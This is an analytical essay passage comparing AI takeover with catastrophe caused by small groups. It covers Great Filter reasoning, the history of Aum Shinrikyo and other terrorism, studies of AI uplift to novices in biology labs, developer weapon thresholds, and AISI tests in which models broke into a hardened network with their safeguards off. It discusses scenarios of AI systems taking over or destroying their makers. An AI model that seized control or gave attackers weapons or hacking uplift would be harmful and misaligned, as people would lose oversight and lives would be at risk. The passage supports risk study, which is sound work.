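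This creates a problem for the small-group explanation too. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* argues that AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must stop civilisations before they can build AI. If small groups are the filter, they must therefore stop almost every civilisation before it reaches that point. If AI came first in only one civilisation in a thousand, 10,000 out of ten million would still have a chance to expand, whether or not their AI obeyed them. On Earth, AI and the technology that could let small groups cause a catastrophe are developing at about the same time, so it seems unlikely that the latter would almost always come first.

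### Garrett's case for AI as the filter

Some scientists nevertheless think that AI could be the filter. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) raised the possibility for an audience of intelligence analysts. The astronomer Michael Garrett made the best-known case in a 2024 paper in *Acta Astronautica*, and summarised his idea in *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, an article in The Conversation.

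Garrett argues that AI improves quickly, while lasting settlements on other planets take a long time to establish. He therefore expects civilisations to develop artificial superintelligence while they still depend on one planet, where a single disaster can end them. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, quotes his estimate that civilisations would then be able to communicate for only about 100 to 200 years. Wilman and colleagues explain that Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation with otherwise optimistic assumptions, and gets one or two communicating civilisations in the galaxy at any time. People would therefore be very unlikely to detect one.

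The short lifetime of civilisations explains the lack of radio signals better than the lack of visible machines. If one or two civilisations exist at a time and each lasts for 100 to 200 years, a new one must appear about once a century, or ten million times over the past billion years. Suppose that each left behind an AI system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of spreading across the galaxy. About 10,000 would have done so, and one would be enough to make the galaxy look inhabited. Short lifetimes therefore explain the absence of visible machines only if the machines almost always disappear too.

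Garrett is aware that machines would be well suited to space travel. He takes the absence of civilisations that span whole star systems or galaxies as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. But that absence does not identify AI as the filter, because it does not explain why the machines stop too. Centauri Dreams makes this objection, since a machine culture's activities should also become visible. It mentions that AI weapons might lead to nuclear war, which could leave neither people nor machines. That would fit the lack of visible civilisations, but it would not be a takeover, because no AI system would end up in control.

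Wilman and colleagues also find the implications "less clear-cut" than Garrett does. An AI system might threaten the species that built it, but the idea that it would also threaten itself or AI systems from other planets is more speculative. They note that many researchers expect any aliens we encounter to be machines, partly because machines could survive long journeys better than living creatures.

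The sky could also be silent because hidden self-copying machines from elsewhere destroy young civilisations before they can spread. Wilman and colleagues discuss this "deadly probes" scenario, in which one takeover long ago could have silenced an entire galaxy and the probes would eventually attack humanity. This would reverse the usual argument, since the empty sky would be evidence of a hostile AI. Hanson doubts that such a system would be stable. He told Howell that if there were several species of destroyers, they would end up trying to smash each other.

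### A worked example

The visibility argument can change which danger seems more likely to be the filter without changing which is larger on Earth. The table gives four hypotheses with invented probabilities. In the second and third rows, the danger destroys practically every civilisation, so it would almost certainly destroy ours. For the other two rows, suppose Earth faces a 10% risk of AI takeover and a 2% risk of a small-group catastrophe.

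| Hypothesis | Probability before looking at the sky | Chance of a silent sky if true | Probability after seeing silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations like ours are extremely rare | 60% | 100% | 87.6% |
| They are common, and small groups destroy nearly all of them | 5% | 100% | 7.3% |
| They are common, and AI takes over nearly all of them | 15% | 10% | 2.2% |
| They are common, and many survive | 20% | 10% | 2.9% |

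The 10% figures allow for some general reason why expanding civilisations would be invisible, such as the impossibility of travel between stars. Multiplying each hypothesis's first probability by its chance of silence gives 60%, 5%, 1.5% and 2%. The last column shows each of these as a share of their total, 68.5%.

AI takeover starts out three times as likely as small groups to be the common fate of civilisations, but once we account for the absence of visible alien civilisations, small groups are more than three times as likely as AI. The risks on Earth change much less. The total risk of takeover falls from 23% to about 11%, while the small-group risk rises from 6.6% to about 9%. Takeover is still the larger danger, mainly because the first row now has most of the probability, and in that row the absence of visible civilisations is not evidence about the risks ahead.

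A 5% chance that small groups destroy practically every civilisation is also very generous, since they would have to do so very reliably. If the second and third rows had started at 0.5% and 1.5%, with the difference added to the first row, updating on the silence would have reduced the takeover risk only from 11.3% to 10.1%, and raised the small-group risk from 2.5% to 2.6%.

### Uncertainty about the origin of life

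The absence of visible alien civilisations is weak evidence because civilisations may be rare for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. This is the main point of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, which argues that the paradox seems so strong because people multiply single best guesses and ignore how uncertain each guess is. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* reports that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord suggest the uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude.

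Suppose that life begins on either one suitable planet in a thousand or one in 10⁴⁰, and that the two rates are equally likely. There is then an even chance that Earth's life is alone in the observable universe. The average of the two rates is about one in 2,000, so a person who knew only the average would expect a universe full of life and be much too surprised to see no sign of it.

Observing silence can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most one divided by how likely silence was beforehand. In the worked example silence was 68.5% likely, so even a danger that leaves no trace could become at most 1.46 times as likely. If other civilisations had a 99% chance of being absent or invisible, the factor would be at most 1.01. The visibility argument can still reduce the probability that takeover is the common fate of civilisations by a larger factor, but it makes little difference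 to anyone who already thought civilisations were rare.

### Civilisations that expand too fast to see

Expanding machines might also be common but hard to see. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a Shtetl-Optimized blog post prompted by conversations with Hanson, suggests that humanity probably already has competitors elsewhere in the universe. Hanson's model of expanding civilisations helps explain how they could exist even though we see no sign of them.

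A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a fraction *v* of the speed of light fills a sphere whose radius is *v* times the distance its first light has travelled. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, it therefore occupies *v*³ of the region from which anyone could see it. At half the speed of light this is 12.5%, so most observers would have plenty of warning. At 99% it is 97%, and only observers in the remaining 3% can see the civilisation before it arrives. Since people can exist only where no civilisation has arrived yet, they should usually expect to see nothing, even if the universe contains many civilisations expanding this fast.

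If this raised the chance of silence in the third and fourth rows of the table from 10% to 50%, takeover would again be more likely than small groups to be a common fate, at 9.1% against 6.1%. But if fast-expanding civilisations were common, they would fill the available space early, and most young civilisations with empty skies would exist much earlier in the universe's history than we do, a difficulty that commenters on Lewis's post discussed. The galaxy also had many habitable planets hundreds of millions of years ago, and something must explain why no expansion from any of them reached Earth. Fast expansion therefore weakens the visibility argument less for our own galaxy than for distant ones.

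### Reasoning from one's own existence

The most serious disagreement is about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. The self-indication assumption (SIA) holds that existing is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like oneself. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) applies this assumption to the filter. Few civilisations reach our stage if the filter is early, but many reach it and then fail if the filter is late. SIA therefore strongly supports a late filter, even without new evidence about weapons or AI.

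SIA can reverse the ranking of the two risks in the worked example. Suppose there is one civilisation like ours in the first row and ten million in each of the other three. SIA multiplies the probabilities of those three rows by ten million, which makes the first negligible. The probability that small groups are the common fate is then 59%, compared with 18% for AI takeover. On Earth, the small-group risk would be about 59% and the takeover risk about 20%. A person's view of SIA can therefore affect this comparison more than anything they know about laboratories or language models.

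Rejecting SIA may not be enough to avoid a late filter. Its main rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* explains that, under SSA, you are more likely to be in a world where a larger proportion of people might be you. If most civilisations went on to fill galaxies, nearly everyone would live after the expansion began, so it would be strange to find ourselves before it. Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace* summarises a longer work in which Grace argues that SIA, SSA and a third common principle all imply larger future filter steps than people would otherwise expect.

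*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's model ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and any argument about the filter depends on how long civilisations have had to appear and spread. SIA would also favour every other explanation in which civilisations are common but quiet, such as interstellar travel being difficult or governments forbidding it, so the small-group explanation would get only part of the increase in probability.

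Finally, SIA might support a different conclusion. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out that a civilisation which had spread between galaxies could run vast numbers of simulations of people like us. Under SIA, we would then probably be in one of them, run by a civilisation that got past the filter. The empty sky we see would in that case be poor evidence about what destroys civilisations outside the simulation.

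## What past attacks by small groups show

Even the worst past attacks by small groups killed far fewer people than a global catastrophe would. Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. The largest, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people. The next largest, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500, and Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 later killed about 1,200. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's population dies, which would now be about 1.2 billion people, or 400,000 times the toll of 11 September.

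Biological attacks, which worry most writers on small groups, have killed far fewer people. The deadliest by an individual or small group, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed five.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside a state, according to Bleek in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which included interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. The cult owned about two dozen properties in Japan and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

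Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, taught in 1985 that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. According to *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), the cult expected a third world war that people with "great karma" or the cult's protection would survive. Aum therefore wanted a catastrophe short of human extinction.

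Aum's violence grew gradually. When a follower drowned by accident during a ritual in 1988, the leaders secretly burned the body. They then killed a friend of his who tried to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members worked in the weapons facilities, often probably without knowing what they were making, so Aum didn't need to recruit many people willing to help with mass murder. Members of the inner circle found it hard to leave because of the crimes they had already committed.

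In 1990 and 1993, the cult released large quantities of material that it hoped would spread botulinum toxin or anthrax. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. He expects that even with one, its members would have struggled to grow it, infected themselves, and spread it too badly to hurt many other people.

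The police did little to limit the harm. They once took samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell, but did not test them until after the subway attack in 1995. In 1990, however, the arrest of three leaders for a fraudulent land purchase made the cult fear a raid, and it dismantled its weapons facilities for a time.

Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (1999), though other counts of the dead range from 12 to 14. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the interview study, explained at its launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas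 a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) takes the failure of such a rich and motivated group as a sign that biological mass murder is far harder than many had claimed. That seems right for the 1990s, but Aum was also unusually inept. Its members dreamed of plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and visited Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines. Bleek thinks that bungling contributed as much to the failure as the inherent difficulty of the work, and that a later group might do better. He also notes that the cult kept trying after its failures until something worked.

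The sender of the anthrax letters, apparently the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, had the professional skill that Aum lacked, and the anthrax was real. But anthrax does not spread from person to person, and a few letters to the media and Congress could expose only a limited number of people. Unlike Aum, the sender apparently had no ambition to start an apocalypse. According to Bleek, Aum's attempt and the letters are the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or any airborne biological weapon.

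### Who would want to end humanity

To examine motive, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines that everyone on Earth has a button that would destroy humanity. Someone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to want everyone else dead and not value their own survival. Torres argues that this rules out states and most terrorists. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not reclaim Northern Ireland by destroying humanity.

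Torres thinks the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would probably have pressed the button, because they wanted the most spectacular massacre possible and were ready to die. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in 2010, wanted people to stop having children, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed the button if it sterilised everyone. But Torres found no notable group that had combined suicide with the wish to kill everyone. Some religious groups, like Aum, wanted most of the world to die but expected to survive, while the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who died in 1997 killed only themselves.

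In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later separated four aims that people tend to lump together: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Kaczynski wanted to destroy civilisation, and Aum wanted to start an apocalyptic war. This matters for the comparison with AI takeover because most known enemies of humanity wanted outcomes that could leave survivors able to rebuild.

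In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) ask whether people who want to exterminate humanity could succeed. They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people have this aim. But they think a group has a much better chance than an individual, and most of its members would have to share the motive. Few ideologies could supply it. One holds that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it, and another that humanity must disappear for the sake of nature. The radical environmental group RISE, for example, wanted to kill everyone except a small band of enlightened revolutionaries who would repopulate the Earth. A third is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about minimising suffering, which could imply that it would be best if nobody were left to suffer. Kallenborn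 and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had adopted this as its programme.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambition of such groups has "vastly outweighed their capability", and that the chance of terrorists causing extinction or a global collapse is extremely low in the near to medium term. They think direct attacks would need extraordinary ability, while easier methods would depend on luck and timing. For instance, saboteurs could doom humanity by disrupting a mission to deflect an asteroid, but only if a large asteroid were about to hit. Terrorists could also unintentionally make another danger worse. In one example, a government hurriedly removes the safeguards from a superintelligent system to hunt down a terrorist group, and the system becomes the threat. If the system then took control, the catastrophe would count as AI takeover, even though a small group's attack had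 set it off.

We can learn little about accidents from studies of motive. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of pressing the button by mistake, which gives about a 99% chance of doom per decade. This calculation uses the same mathematics as Sotos's model and depends just as heavily on the assumption that such a button exists. Real accidents may still have done more harm than real attacks. Torres mentions that the 2009 swine flu pandemic may trace back to a laboratory mistake in the 1970s. If so, that mistake led to far more deaths than any terrorist attack.

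### Why skill has been hard to acquire

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that tacit knowledge is a bigger obstacle to making a biological weapon than materials or published papers. Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that people acquire by working alongside someone who already has it. One Soviet institute, for example, designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent samples and extensive written instructions to the factories that were to produce them. The factory staff were trained and had the official support of a superpower, but they could not produce the weapons until the designers came to help, according to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. The anthrax weapon took five years to produce at the plant in Kazakhstan.

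Organisation also matters. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that management and working relationships could determine whether a programme succeeded, and that the same obstacles affected large state programmes, South Africa's smaller one and Aum. Secrecy makes these obstacles worse because people in hiding cannot freely share what they learn. Her 2015 book of the same name describes bioweapons development as slow and expensive, with results that rarely match the investment. This is good evidence that money alone is not enough. But states wanted reliable weapons for military use, and a group that needed only one release of a contagious pathogen might not have to meet such a high standard.

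Technology could weaken these obstacles. Kallenborn and Ackerman point to an annual competition in which school and undergraduate teams do genetic engineering that several years earlier had required experienced staff in advanced laboratories. Ouagrham-Gormley is more sceptical. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), she argued that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve.

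In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work. It is weaker evidence about biology if Danzig is right that chemistry is more like following a recipe. Breivik also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek reports no evidence that he obtained any.

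New technology improves a group's odds more when it removes more obstacles. Suppose an attack has five steps and a group has a 10% chance of completing each, so its overall chance is one in 100,000. A tool that makes one step certain raises this only to one in 10,000, but an adviser who raises the chance at every step to 50% makes it one in 32. Aum would probably have failed at several steps, so a better strain would not have been enough. Good advice at every step might have helped it much more, if its leaders had listened.

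### What eighty years without a catastrophe can prove

No small group has caused a global catastrophe in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War. If the annual hazard had been constant at *h*, the chance of 80 years without such a catastrophe would be (1 − *h*)⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when *h* is about 3.7%, so the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any annual hazard up to that figure.

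| Constant annual hazard | Chance of 80 years without a catastrophe | Risk over the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The record is strong evidence against the first row and almost no evidence against the others. It is too short to distinguish an annual hazard of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, although the risk over the century is almost ten times higher at 0.1%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The 3.7% upper limit is not an estimate of the hazard, and nothing in the record suggests that the hazard was anywhere near that high.

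Even this limit assumes that small groups could have caused a global catastrophe throughout the period. For most of those years, probably no non-state group could have made a weapon that powerful. If small groups have had that ability for only ten years, the upper limit is about 26% a year. If they still lack it, the absence of past catastrophes is no evidence about what will happen once they have it.

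Counting attempts instead of years does not help much. Only two efforts to use anthrax or an airborne biological weapon are known, so the absence of a catastrophe is compatible with a chance of success as high as 78% per attempt. Nobody believes the chance was that high, but the reasons for doubting it come from studying why the attempts achieved so little. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that failed attempts may be a biased guide because a successful one may differ from them.

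Humanity's survival so far may also be weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because an extinction would leave nobody to record it. Every generation that looks back will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous its past was. Some philosophers would still treat survival as evidence of low risk, and the self-indication assumption supports them, because it favours hypotheses on which more people like us exist. The problem is smaller for disasters that leave survivors, since people would know if a small group had killed a tenth of humanity in 1980.

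### What ordinary attacks say about extreme ones

Small attacks are much more common than large ones, so there is more data on them. In Clauset and Woodard's simplest model of attacks with at least ten deaths, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*⁻¹·⁴. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are therefore about 25 times as rare as attacks that kill at least 100.

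To find out whether 11 September was a freak event, Clauset and Woodard removed it from the data and fitted their models to thousands of random resamplings of the remaining attacks. They then calculated the chance of at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 as deadly as the one in New York. Two versions of the simplest model gave about 30% and 35%, while two other models that fitted the data about equally well gave 19% and 11%. The largest attack in the remaining data killed about 500 people, yet there was a substantial chance of one more than five times as deadly, which suggests that the worst attack so far is a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

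The result also depends on how often people attack. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of another attack on that scale if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and a 19–46% chance if there were 2,000. The yearly number can change quickly. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Extending curves like this one to a global catastrophe gives results that deserve little trust, because a tenth of humanity is almost 300,000 times the death toll of the deadliest attack in the data. Clauset and Woodard don't make this calculation, but at 2,000 attacks a year, the simplest model implies a yearly chance of about one in 800 million that an attack kills a tenth of humanity. They also fitted a curve to international attacks, where attacker and target come from different countries, and this curve falls much more slowly.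 If 12% of attacks are international, as in the database, extending that curve, which they don't do either, gives a yearly chance of roughly one in a million, several hundred times higher.

The type of weapon matters more than the choice of curve. Guns and conventional explosives account for most of the deaths, and no conventional bomb can kill hundreds of millions of people. A contagious pathogen might kill hardly anyone or spread around the world. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), they suggest that the regular pattern of attack sizes may allow accurate estimates for large attacks from data on much smaller ones. That is reasonable if the same processes produce both, which would no longer be true with a new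 kind of weapon.

### Whether the future will resemble the record

Sceptics can point out that few people want to kill on a global scale, and that those who do have been poor at science or management, or have chosen simpler weapons. Even Aum, which had laboratories and thousands of members, killed fewer people in its most famous attack than many truck bombs have. On this reading, the low death toll reflects something lasting about people and organisations, and people who warn about the end of the world have repeatedly underestimated how hard it is to cause.

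The same history can be read the opposite way, as showing that successful attacks have been rare because few people have had the skill to carry them out. Amodei worries that AI could give that skill to people who have only the motive. If so, technology is removing the protection that scarce skill has provided, and decades of failed attacks would offer little reassurance about the future.

A new weapon might also attract people who hardly appear in the history of terrorism. Someone who thinks the world would be better without humans, because of what people do to animals or because life involves suffering, may have no reason to plant a bomb, since a small attack would add to the suffering without bringing extinction any closer. Such people could have lived quietly throughout the period the databases cover. If extinction became achievable, some of them might try to cause it, and a few could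 be capable and patient enough to work in secret for years. Projections based on statistics of political terrorism would not account for them.

It is hard to know how many such people there are because, according to the theory, they would leave few traces. But they do not always wait for a better weapon. In 2025 a man with extreme views against procreation bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. His attack shows that people with such motives can turn violent, but it was crude and did not resemble the work of a careful scientist.

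The sceptical reading fits the past better, and it justifies low estimates as long as the obstacles that stopped Aum remain. It is a weak basis for predicting what will happen if those obstacles disappear. The opposing view takes more account of new technology, but supporting it requires independent evidence that ordinary people can now complete the difficult steps. Past attacks cannot provide that evidence, because the attackers did not have the new tools.

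AI takeover has no comparable record. No takeover has occurred in the past 80 years either, but for nearly all of that time no AI system could have attempted one, so the upper limit of 3.7% a year that the same formula would give is meaningless. Takeover also has no counterpart to Aum, a serious and well-funded attempt whose failure researchers could study by interviewing the people responsible. The history of terrorism can therefore change an estimate of the danger from small groups, but not the estimate for takeover.

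## Controlled tests of AI help to attackers and of AI misbehaviour

Experiments can provide some of the evidence that the historical record lacks. Researchers have measured how much more people with little training can do when an AI system helps them. They have also put AI systems in simulations where breaking the rules would help the system finish a task.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic,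 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

The trial lasted eight weeks, with a four-hour session every weekday. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. The organisers taught participants safety but no laboratory technique, and told them only the goal of each task. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) made up the core sequence.

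| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

One fewer person completed the core sequence with AI than without it, a difference too small to mean much. AI seems to have helped with growing cells, although the difference was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. Participants with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the whole trial, completion rates were higher with AI for 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74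 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but poor evidence that they had no effect.

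Even a modest uplift could matter if it applied at every step of a long project. In the earlier example of a five-step attack with a 10% chance of success at each step, an uplift of 1.42 at every step would raise the overall chance from one in 100,000 to about one in 17,000, and an uplift of 2.62 would raise it to about one in 810. The trial does not show that uplift compounds in this way. The same statistical model gave an uplift of only 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole, with a similarly wide interval.

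The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas Aum kept trying for years.

### Why test scores and laboratory success diverge

Computer-based tests had suggested that AI might help more than this. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that do not require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The best models outscore experts on such tests, and Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because of these scores. In the trial, however, those models did little or nothing to help novices complete the core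 sequence.

Novices also do better on computer tests when they have AI. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, and its partners found that novices using language models could outperform trained experts on several biosecurity tests. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on that study, points out that the novices' accuracy was 5% without AI and 17% with it. Most of their answers were still wrong even with AI, and the study did not test laboratory work.

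Hong and colleagues suggest that because experts write the questions, the tests overstate how useful models are to novices. An expert describes a problem in precise technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may follow bad advice for days. Participants in the trial averaged about 23 prompts a day, but those who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. 40% of participants never gave a model an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

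The models also made mistakes of their own. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of participants' notebooks and conversations with the models by RAND, a research institute, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The reanalysis focused on a step in the DNA task that takes no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 participants who requested materials as having chosen correctly, because the right pieces were among those they requested. But many of them then used the wrong pieces. Only 29 made a choice that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

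Hands-on skill appears to be less of an obstacle than the 21% success rate (12 of 56) suggests, because the rate was 41% (12 of 29) among people who made the right choice. If all 60 had made that choice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so current models would probably give more uplift than the trial measured.

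In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio go further. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience as a defence. This conflicts with Ouagrham-Gormley's findings from the history of weapons programmes. The trial partly supports both views. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence.

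Existing tests may not clearly show when models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although difficult ones still separate newer models from older ones. Another laboratory trial would be more convincing, but it would take time. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Companies had released stronger models by the time the results appeared, and there seems to be no comparable trial of 2026 models yet.

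### What developers conclude about weapons

AI companies cannot wait a year to decide whether to release a model, so they rely on shorter tests and expert judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that, based on this and other tests, the company could not rule out a level of uplift that called for stricter safeguards, and it released the model with them.

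Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed one of Anthropic's decisions, explains that a model would reach CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need for such a weapon.

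In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below the CB-2 threshold, and these limited its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic added biological safeguards before releasing the model. OpenAI calls its corresponding levels High and Critical, and rates the biological and chemical capability of its model GPT-6 Astra as High.

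Anthropic credits Opus 5.5 with CB-1 capabilities, whereas a laboratory trial found little uplift. The findings differ partly because Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial. They also serve different purposes, since a company deciding whether to add safeguards has reason to assume that a model has a dangerous ability if its tests cannot rule that out. Nobody has demonstrated that a science graduate using Opus 5.5 could make such a weapon.

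The evidence on CB-2 comes from experts working with the models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from one exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But none of the plans that experts have submitted in these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was also poor at identifying which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

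Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 should not count as CB-2, but he asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. This is a fair criticism, because a company could pass the threshold without noticing if each model is only modestly better than the last and no one has said in advance what score would be too high. Anthropic said in June that the same decision was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

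### Breaking into computer networks

Language models can carry out cyberattacks from start to finish, so researchers can test this ability without human participants. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of its hardest test so far. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

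The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small, and nobody was on duty to notice the intrusion and respond. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Help Net Security adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

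Safeguards should stop many people from using such models for attacks, but perhaps not for long. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. A company cannot monitor how people use a model that runs on their own computers, or withdraw it after an attack.

### Experiments on misbehaviour

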